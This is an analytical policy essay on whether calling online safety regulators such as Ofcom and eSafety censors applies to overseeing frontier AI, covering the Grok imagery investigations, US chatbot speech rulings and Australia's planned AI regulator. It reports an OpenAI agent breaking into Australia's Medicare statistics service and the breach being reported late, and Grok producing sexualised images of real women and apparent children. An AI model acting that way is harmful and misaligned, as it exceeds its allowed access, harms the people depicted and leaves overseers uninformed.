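Ofcom rejects the first step. When it opened its investigation of X in January 2026, it said "Ofcom is not a censor" because it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reprints the statement. It is accurate about Ofcom, but eSafety does order the removal of particular posts, and a systems duty also affects what people can read, as X's restriction of the Gaza video showed. The first step is therefore true only in the sense that both agencies have a content mandate, not in the sense that they mainly suppress opinions, since most of Ofcom's cases concern pornography, child abuse material and intimate images.

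The second step is plausible for chatbots. At a panel on Capitol Hill in September, Corbin Barthold of the technology trade group NetChoice argued that restricting a chatbot mainly restricts the people who use it (transcribed in NetCaucus, 2026). He pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle himself has no First Amendment rights.

But frontier models do more than answer questions. At the same event, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asked how the First Amendment applies to an AI agent that buys the wrong plane ticket. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics service wasn't conveying a message to anyone. It worked by writing text and code, but so does a human hacker, and nobody thinks that makes a break-in speech. The second step therefore holds for most chat but not for much of what agents do.

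The third step predicts how officials will behave. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without having any view on politics, and a court can stop an agency that goes beyond its statute. But eSafety's staff used an informal message to get Celine Baumgarten's video hidden when they knew they could not order it, and an official who could delay a model's release would have much more leverage. If that official remarked in a security meeting that the model was too critical of the government's immigration policy, the developer might quietly retrain it. Baumgarten could go to the tribunal because she knew that X had hidden her video, but the model's users would not know that its answers had changed.

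This is a serious danger, but it comes mainly from the power to delay a release, which would give the same opportunity to an agency that had never regulated online content. Governments can also influence models without an online safety regulator. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Experience regulating content may make an agency more inclined to interfere with a model's answers, but there is little evidence either way, because neither Ofcom nor eSafety has overseen a frontier model.

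The last step is about what companies and officials will accept, and some developers are asking for more regulation. In September 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy in Europe, urged Britain to legislate. According to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026), he said "We support stronger UK rules for the handful of companies, including OpenAI", that build the most powerful systems. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the United Nations that AI needs international coordination.

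These statements show that leading developers do not regard all supervision of AI as censorship. Developers that want rules could still object to Ofcom as the enforcer, and US officials might oppose an arrangement that the companies would accept.

### Three demands on one developer

Whether "censorship" is a fair word also depends on what an overseer asks for. Suppose a regulator makes three demands of a company about to release a new model. The company must stop the model from giving answers that encourage eating disorders, hand over the results of tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and report an incident in which one of its AI agents broke into a government computer system.

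The demand about eating disorders regulates expression directly, because the regulator makes the company stop the model from expressing a particular attitude to a particular subject. In one respect it goes further than a removal notice, because it covers every such answer to every user in advance. The company would probably also block more than the rule requires, so a nurse who asked how little an anorexic patient can eat before her heart is in danger might get a refusal. There may still be good reasons for the rule, especially for children, but they would have to justify a restriction on speech.

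The censorship charge has very little force against a regulator's demand for test results, because the demand does not change any of the model's answers. Evaluators might ask the model several hundred questions about growing and spreading a pathogen, or compare how far novices get with and without its help, and the company would send the regulator the scores. This restricts the company's freedom to keep quiet, but it has to disclose only a measurement. The charge has some force against what the regulator does with the results. If the scores are alarming, the regulator may insist on safeguards, which often make the model refuse certain questions, and a biology student may lose some harmless answers as a result.

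The demand about the break-in hardly regulates expression. The regulator is asking which system the agent entered, when, and what the company has done since, much as an environmental agency would ask a chemical firm about a leak. The company could reasonably worry about the cost of reporting or the safety of its trade secrets, but not about anyone's freedom to speak.

Most frontier AI oversight resembles the second and third demands. The power to halt a release is harder to classify, because a regulator could use it to enforce any of the three. A law that let an agency halt a release only for dangerous capabilities or weak security would give the agency little control over expression. If the agency could also halt a release for "harmful content", the third step of the argument would be much more convincing.

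### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech in American law

The First Amendment does not bind British or Australian regulators, but American rulings affect what American companies and officials call censorship. American judges have not yet settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

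On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying her beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the Supreme Court protects, but had not explained how they were alike.

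Conway also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that tool's decisions than like a rule written by a person. She allowed Garcia's product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed.

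The ruling postponed the question of whether chatbot output is speech, and several free-speech specialists thought Conway should have answered it. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), called the First Amendment discussion weird and guessed that the defence lawyers would take the words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) urged a higher court to step in, because early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. EFF, which filed a brief with CDT, warned that a government could ban chatbots that criticise it if their output had no protection.

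That case ended in a settlement, and no higher court answered the question (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). A Georgia state court had suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* The next important ruling may come from a suit against OpenAI by a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply to the company's First Amendment defence. The Columbia Journalism Review described the case as still in its early stages.

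Lyons argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, and American judges will probably agree, since listeners have a well-established right to receive information that does not depend on machines having rights. If they do, the demand about eating disorders would be hard to defend in an American court, at least where it covers adults. But protection for chatbot answers would make little difference to the demand for a report on the break-in.

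Not all American officials treat action over a chatbot's answers as censorship either. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the case could give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators which chatbot problems to regulate.

### Compelled reports about content and about safety

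The demand for test results raises a different issue in American law, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In the leading case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment.

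In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment. They require a company to say what it counts as hate speech and whether it acts against it, which means taking a public position on a question that divides the country. The court applied its strictest test, and California could not show that it needed the reports. The state agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce that part of the law.

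A developer could try to use this ruling against a law on safety disclosures, but its success would depend on what the law required it to disclose. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the services they advertise. The number of test questions about pathogens that a model answered correctly and the date on which an agent entered a government system are both facts. A company's opinion on whether its model threatens democracy is neither factual nor uncontroversial, and a judge might well refuse to let a state force the company to disclose it.

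Some safety reports would fall between the two, because a risk assessment combines measurements with judgements about how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable. The same appeals court's earlier ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows that judges become suspicious when the risk is that somebody will read harmful material. They would probably be less suspicious if the risk were theft or a cyberattack, because the company would not have to judge anyone's speech. No American court seems to have tested this on a frontier safety report. In March 2026, though, a federal judge refused to suspend a Californian law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Musk's AI company, had challenged the law partly as compelled speech.

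These cases help separate the regulators' two kinds of work. Ofcom demanded data from X, Meta and TikTok that included content moderation figures, so its demand was closer to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* than a biological weapons test would be. An American lawyer could object to that demand and accept the test without being inconsistent.

### Ofcom, eSafety and the Grok images

The closest thing to a practical test of whether the censorship charge carries over to AI models began in late December 2025. X users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform, to show the women in bikinis or undress them further, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to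 be women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head was one of the five Europeans on the State Department's December list, gave a larger figure. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The campaign group is critical of X and extrapolated the total from a sample, but even a small fraction of that total would be a large number of images.

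Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026) shows that, between those dates, an Ofcom official emailed eSafety's Inman Grant to ask what she had seen, because Ofcom was due to decide its next steps that Monday. She replied in under two hours that it would be good to compare notes and see how they could use their "respective approaches". Critics who suspect foreign regulators of working together against American companies are right that these two cooperated, but the emails were about fake nudes and child abuse material, which American law also restricts.

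Musk had by then accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor and, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026), of wanting to suppress free speech. X nevertheless changed the product, first letting only paying users use the image tool in replies, which British ministers considered an insult to the victims. It then announced that Grok would stop undressing real people where doing so is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

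The investigation covered less than the public argument suggested. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could examine how X had assessed the risk and how quickly it took the images down, but not the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over a narrower matter, the age checks that the Act requires of services that publish pornography. Ofcom also played down the idea of blocking X, writing that it was unlikely to seek such blocks routinely because the law sets a high bar and a block could affect freedom of expression in the UK.

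eSafety's part was smaller at first. By 9 January eSafety had seen complaints about sexualised Grok images rise from almost none to several in a couple of weeks, and it promised removal notices where the images met the legal test. It had written to X the day before about a much older problem. Users were advertising child abuse material on X with innocent-looking hashtags, and eSafety had not found such material as easily on any other mainstream service. X took down the particular items that eSafety reported, but was arguing in court about which industry rules applied to the platform as a whole.

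eSafety then opened a second investigation into X over the Grok images, as Rintoul, in *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X*, reports. Two months after Australia's new codes on AI services began in March, eSafety (2026) used them against a different company, directing a "nudify" service to comply. It chose this service partly because the operator had shown no willingness to cooperate.

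Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X nine months after opening its case, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It had dropped the part of the case about children for the time being, without making any findings, because X had closed the gap in its age checks. The investigation now concerns only illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

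This record fits badly with the third step of the transfer argument. Ofcom had a popular cause, a hostile company and an AI model that was plainly causing harm, and it still kept to the platform duties in its statute and narrowed the case over time. But a regulator that needs more than nine months to reach a provisional view on publicly visible pictures would struggle to oversee frontier models, which developers might replace in less time.

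### Whether the charge persuaded anyone

Americans reacted less to the images than to what Britain might do about them. Sarah Rogers's warning was about a ban on X. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, threatened to propose sanctions on Britain if it blocked the site. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, met Vice President JD Vance that week and said Vance had agreed that the images were unacceptable. This is Lammy's account of a private conversation, but Vance did not publicly defend the images.

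Other Americans wanted tougher action than Ofcom had taken. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the problem, in a letter that a member of the public quoted to eSafety. California's attorney general began his own investigation. Without objection, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images.

Minnesota went further and banned the technology. Under its law, companies may not let users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph does not. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with only one vote against, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS coverage. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI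 LLC v. Ellison*.

The free-speech argument had more success in court. xAI sued in late July 2026, days before the ban took effect, claiming that the law restricted speech too broadly. On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, so it did not rule that nudification tools are protected speech.

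xAI has also found support among people who dislike it. Mike Masnick, whose post appears in Masnick and Gellis, *strict scrutiny*, thinks that Grok deserves to be shunned for the images but that Minnesota's ban is "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. As MPR News describes it, the ban could catch an adult who asks for such a picture of herself, or a satirist who wants to show a politician as an emperor without clothes.

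The censorship charge persuaded few people that a regulator should leave fake nudes of real women and children alone. It was more persuasive against measures that would also stop lawful speech, such as a block on all of X or a badly drafted ban on a tool. That is a reason to expect Americans to judge an AI overseer partly by what it does, not only by which agency it is.

But intimate images are the easiest case for a regulator. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked because they insulted President Erdoğan. If Ofcom acted against a chatbot for lawful but offensive answers about immigration, Musk's accusation of censorship would be much closer to the truth, and many people who ignored it in January would probably take it seriously.

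### What US officials say about AI and censorship

Vance linked the two subjects at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He also criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for its rules on taking down content and policing misinformation, and distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. Lammy's account eleven months later is consistent with that distinction.

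In March 2025, Jim Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor speech through AI. His target was the American government, but the letters show that he already thought officials might censor AI models.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the most direct connection that June, when he renamed the government's AI safety institute. He said that for far too long, officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute tested models and had no power over anybody's posts, so the word "censorship" can evidently be applied to an AI overseer that has never regulated content. This supports the transfer argument's prediction that some US officials will reject AI oversight, but undermines its explanation of why. If Britain or Australia chose an agency with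 no content mandate, that agency might face the same complaint.

The White House has also applied free-speech objections to disclosure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment. The order concerned American states, but a federal official who considers a Californian safety report compelled speech would probably object to a British one too. A regulator that demands test results is therefore more exposed to the censorship charge than the logic of the charge would suggest.

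The same month, the State Department told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to refuse those who had taken part in censoring Americans. If American officials applied the same scrutiny to visiting regulators, an Ofcom engineer who had moved from social media regulation to testing AI models could have trouble visiting a laboratory in San Francisco. That would be a real case of taint, because her earlier content work would hinder her work on AI.

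Statements from 2026 are less specific. In February Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the AI summit in Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, but he objected to bureaucracy and central control more than to limits on speech. In March the White House sent Congress its proposals for a national AI law. In a section on preventing censorship, it asked Congress to stop the federal government from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons. This is the same danger as in the third step of the transfer argument, except that the officials who might apply the pressure are American.

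None of these statements names Ofcom or eSafety as a possible overseer of frontier AI. When US officials name the two agencies, they complain about posts, platforms and age limits, and the Grok dispute involved a chatbot only because it was part of X. The evidence that Americans would reject either agency as an AI overseer is therefore indirect. Their silence on the question does not show consent, because neither the British nor the Australian government has asked them to accept such an arrangement.

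## Whom governments have chosen to oversee frontier AI, and why

Neither Britain nor Australia has chosen its online safety regulator to oversee frontier AI. Australia plans a new regulator. Britain relies on a research institute that has no legal powers, though in October 2026 ministers asked Parliament to give the government some legal powers. Ministers have said little about why they did not choose Ofcom or eSafety, so any claim that the censorship dispute explains the choice is mostly inference.

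### Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public government website. The information has since become public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. He was angrier that OpenAI had waited until September to report the breach (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

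The government asked its own agencies for a rapid review. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties that these companies would have:

- keep security controls in place while they develop and deploy models;
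- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents, which include a model acting against its developers' intentions;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- update their practices as the standards change.

The government promises "significant" penalties but has not said how large they will be. It expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. Until then, Mills notes, the thresholds and the method of enforcement also remain unsettled.

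Criminal charges are a more distant possibility. It is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the review asked the government to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new rules. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit this offence if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The offence is attractive for AI because prosecutors would probably not have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in. The government has accepted the recommendation, but that does not commit it to creating the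 offence, because the review only asked agencies to consider options.

Several bodies would share the work:

| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| Office of AI, in the prime minister's department | Drafts the national AI standards |
| New AI safety regulator | Enforces the standards and imposes penalties |
| AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Tests models |
| Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies | Work with the regulator and the institute on security |
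| eSafety | Enforces rules on what chatbots and other online services expose users to |

The regulator could therefore punish a company for refusing a test, but the institute would run the test. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people skilled in testing models and investigating incidents. The question is fair, because the regulator will depend on the institute's findings in any dispute with a developer.

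A bipartisan parliamentary committee had asked for closer supervision. In October it advised Albanese to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The plan adopted independent testing, but the six duties do not include placing experts inside companies. The committee's final report in November called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The new regulator would then answer to that committee as well as to a minister.

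### What eSafety keeps, and the early reactions

There is no public evidence that the government considered eSafety for the job. McGuirk mentions the office only as an earlier example of Australia creating a new kind of regulator. Officials may have discussed the idea in the full review, which the government has withheld, apparently for national security reasons.

eSafety's own contribution to the debate was mostly about content. In October Inman Grant was due to give evidence to the parliamentary inquiry, and AAP's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the regulator was calling for better protection of young people from harmful AI material. When she asked a few weeks later for stronger powers to examine AI systems, she was speaking of online safety regulators and the services they already supervise. Neither statement was a bid to test unreleased models.

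eSafety keeps its powers over consumer AI, and the Digital Duty of Care Act adds to them. The Attorney-General's Department describes the duty as a way to make AI companies build in safety from the start, and lists it alongside separate work on privacy and workplaces under other ministers. OpenAI might thus answer to eSafety if ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to starve herself, and to the new regulator if an agent broke into another government system. Some incidents would concern both. If an agent stole private photographs from a server and posted them online, eSafety would want the pictures removed while the AI regulator investigated the break-in. The bill will have to settle who leads and what the two may tell each other.

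Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry in early October that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. He was speaking before the plan appeared and about only one of its six duties, so he was not endorsing the regulator or its fines.

Washington's position is less clear. When the US ambassador complained about Australian fines in November, he was talking about the Digital Duty of Care. The new regulator will also be able to fine American companies, so a similar complaint seems likely once the Australian government publishes the size of the fines.

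### What British parliamentary committees want

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a week after the Online Safety Act became law. The institute, part of the technology department, grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. It has hired researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it tests models that developers agree to share.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises this work but finds ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The MPs stress that the institute "is not a regulator". Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the institute may not see a model before release or hear about incidents, and there may be no action if it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If government testers thought a model could help a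 novice make a pathogen and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release the model.

The first of these weaknesses has already led to a dispute. *Time* reported that Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

The ten gaps cover all five tasks of frontier AI oversight, including a power to halt releases, which is not on Australia's list. They also include protection for whistleblowers, compensation for victims, and safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot then recall. But the report's summary does not name a body to hold the missing powers, and it mentions neither Ofcom nor a new regulator. It says the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable.

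The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published two months earlier, does call for a new regulator, along with a dedicated AI bill. The committee found that many British regulators deal with some harm from AI, but that no single body coordinates them. The harms it cites include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

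These are mostly harms to people when someone else uses an AI system on them. Australia's regulator would instead concentrate on the most capable models and their developers, so the two proposals have little in common except that both would create a new regulator. Critics could also more easily call the committee's proposal censorship, because a regulator with a duty to prevent discrimination might order a developer to change what a chatbot writes about race. Trump, who has already attacked state AI laws on similar grounds, would presumably object. The committee's new agency could therefore face a stronger censorship charge than Ofcom would if Ofcom tested models only for help with biological weapons.

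### A cyber security bill that reaches AI developers

British ministers took a less direct route in October, when they tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for data centres and for essential services such as energy. In an opinion piece opposing the clause, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) writes that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

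The clause can cover an AI developer because of who its customers are. If a British power company uses an AI model to balance its network, the model and its developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The same could happen if the power company had downloaded an open-weight model from China, although the developer might not know that the company existed.

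According to Elle Smith, the government would hold the new powers. Ofcom could still be involved. It already regulates the cyber security of some internet infrastructure, and a bill ministers introduced in November 2025 extended its role to data centres and let regulators designate critical suppliers in their own sectors. If a data centre depends on an AI developer's model, Ofcom might therefore deal with that developer without using the Online Safety Act.

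The clause came at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, because a power to inspect any important AI developer in the world deserves more than a day's debate. Three weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed statutory access to models as a gap, so either the clause was not yet in force or the MPs did not think it was enough.

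### How two institutes distanced themselves from speech

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Dangerous capabilities were already its main work, but its early plans had also covered effects on society, so its scope changed as well as its name.

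Three days earlier, Vance had spoken against AI censorship at the Paris summit, whose declaration Britain and the United States both declined to sign. The timing suggests that British ministers wanted to reassure Washington, though the official explanation was a sharper focus on national security. They disclaimed any role in judging opinions but kept some interest in content, since the same announcement gave the institute work with the Home Office on AI-generated child abuse images, which are also within Ofcom's remit.

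The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Although Lutnick spoke of censorship, the centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also gained the task of guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. The British institute's closest partner abroad therefore has instructions to resist the kind of rules that Australia plans and British MPs want.

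### Why not Ofcom or eSafety?

Australian ministers gave reasons for the new regulator but did not explain why they passed over eSafety. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, concluded that Australia must work closely with the companies that build the most advanced models, and he wanted independent tests, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

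The closest thing to an official reason for using different institutions came before the November plan, in a speech about the AI Safety Institute by the assistant minister Andrew Charlton. He separated near-term consumer protection from the frontier, where officials must respond to risks that they "cannot yet fully evidence", and thought the two demanded different institutional capability. This also helps explain Britain's choice, since Ofcom has to consult and gather robust evidence before it acts and so would find it hard to respond to a danger that nobody had yet seen.

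National security is the explanation that best fits Australia's decision. A breach of a government system prompted the plan, and two of the ministers who presented it were responsible for defence and cyber security. The regulator will have to work with the Signals Directorate, which handles secrets that a children's safety office has little need to see. But security doesn't fully explain the choice, because the government could give eSafety staff clearances faster than it could set up an agency.

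Lack of technical skill is a good reason not to let eSafety or Ofcom test frontier models, but a weaker reason not to let them enforce the rules. Australia has already separated testing from enforcement, so eSafety could have punished companies based on the institute's tests, much as a court relies on a forensic laboratory.

The need for voluntary access explains Britain's choice better than Australia's. In 2023 no law required a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and companies were more likely to share one with a research team than with an agency that could fine them. Australia plans to make testing compulsory, but Marles still wants close relations with developers, and the plan separates the testers from whoever imposes penalties.

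The censorship dispute is unlikely to have been Britain's original reason for choosing a body other than Ofcom. When ministers set up the institute in 2023, the Online Safety Act was a week old, Ofcom had not enforced any of it, and the American campaign against the Act was more than a year away. The dispute probably influenced the February 2025 statement, but by then the institute was already doing the work.

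The Australian government probably didn't create a separate AI regulator to avoid accusations of censorship. In the month it announced the regulator, it also gave eSafety more power over chatbots and agreed to much larger fines, despite the US Embassy's objections. If it had feared the accusation enough to create a new agency, it would probably have compromised on those measures too. The motive is still possible, because the announcement came during the government's argument with Washington over the Digital Duty of Care, and a cautious minister might have wanted to keep the two subjects apart.

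eSafety also has plenty to do already, with a change of leadership ahead and a year to prepare for the new duty of care. Giving it frontier AI at the same time would have been risky even if nobody had ever called it a censor.

### Whether a new body would escape the dispute

A new agency has no Wakeley case or 4chan fine in its past, which removes one objection, but others concern foreign regulation in general. Elle Smith objects that the British government wants power over AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She doesn't accuse the government of censoring anyone, and a new agency with the same powers would face the same complaint.

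The White House's description of foreign fines as "extortion" would also fit a fine that any other foreign agency imposed on an American developer, and an American court would have the same reasons to refuse to collect it. The new regulators will still be in a better position than Ofcom is with 4chan, because leading developers have customers, and often offices, in those regulators' countries.

A developer's strongest response would be to withhold its models. Elle Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She attributes this to regulatory friction.

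The figures suggest that losing access is a real risk, but they give weaker support to her argument against the clause. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so no such law can have caused the British delays. Other laws can delay releases. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on users' posts. Companies may also launch at home first for commercial reasons. The percentages she gives also don't distinguish models that arrived a week late from models that never arrived. The gap between Britain and the EU is four percentage points, which is small for two places with such different AI laws.

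Ministers have worried for some time about the effect of regulation on AI companies. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised legislation to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The following February the *Guardian* reported that the government had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because it worried that new laws would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers were worried about regulating at all, and Ofcom's reputation had no obvious bearing on their decision.

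Britain could lose two kinds of access, though. Developers have a strong commercial reason to provide the released models that the public and businesses need, but they gain much less from giving government testers models before release. A law could make pre-release testing a condition of selling in Britain, but the market is fairly small, and a developer that found the condition too onerous might leave. Australia will have more to bargain with if it follows its parliamentary committee and ties early access to permission to train models there. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Albanese has already warned against handing Australia's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". How well the threat of refusing permission works will depend on how badly developers want Australian data centres.

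### Three ways to keep oversight apart from speech

Australia has chosen an agency separate from eSafety. The main advantage is that developers and judges don't have to wonder whether an official who asks about a model's biological knowledge also decides which posts Australians may see. The agency can also hire people suited to the job and keep its security work away from a large staff who don't need it. The drawbacks are delay, since legislation is not due until 2027, and duplication, since AI companies will deal with eSafety as well. The separation may also be less complete than it looks if the new agency recruits people from eSafety, because American visa officers have instructions to look closely at applicants who have worked in online safety.

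A government that wants to act faster could put a separate unit inside an existing regulator. To be separate in practice, the unit would need its own head, staff and budget, and a ban on sharing what it learns with the people who regulate content. In Britain that ban would need a new law, because section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 limits what Ofcom may tell outsiders about a business but lets Ofcom use the information for any of its own functions.

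eSafety is already an example of a partial wall. The broadcasting regulator ACMA supplies the commissioner's staff, yet American politicians direct their anger at the commissioner, not at ACMA. A separate name and a separate decision-maker seem to count for something, even when the employees share an employer. ACMA's own work is less provocative, however, so this is weak evidence that a wall could protect an AI unit from association with eSafety.

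The EU is a better test because the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees advanced models, belongs to the same department that enforces the Digital Services Act, the law that Vance and Rubio have attacked as censorship. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft nevertheless signed the EU's code of practice for these models. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it complained of legal uncertainty and overreach, not censorship.

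xAI's choice is the most telling, because Musk has been one of the loudest critics of European speech rules, and the Commission was investigating X at the time. His company still accepted safety commitments to the same institution. The code was a way to show compliance with a binding law, so the signatures don't prove trust. But they do count against the idea that a developer will refuse to deal with an AI overseer just because colleagues down the corridor regulate content.

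The third option is a law that bars the overseer from judging lawful expression. It could apply to a new agency or to a unit inside Ofcom. Parliament might, for example, forbid the overseer to demand a change to a model, delay its release or penalise its developer because of opinions or lawful information in the model's output. The law would need exceptions for listed dangers, such as practical help with a biological weapon, because some of the information involved is lawful to print in a textbook. A developer could then ask a judge to strike down an order that breached this ban. The British institute's 2025 promise gives nobody that right, because a minister made it in an announcement and another minister can drop it.

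The bar would be hard to draft. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports on research in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political questions with chatbots, to find out what makes chatbots persuasive. Some of the researchers worked for the AI Security Institute. If such a test revealed a model that could change most voters' minds, some people would call it a danger to democracy and others very good at arguing. A strict bar would let officials measure the effect but not order the developer to reduce it.

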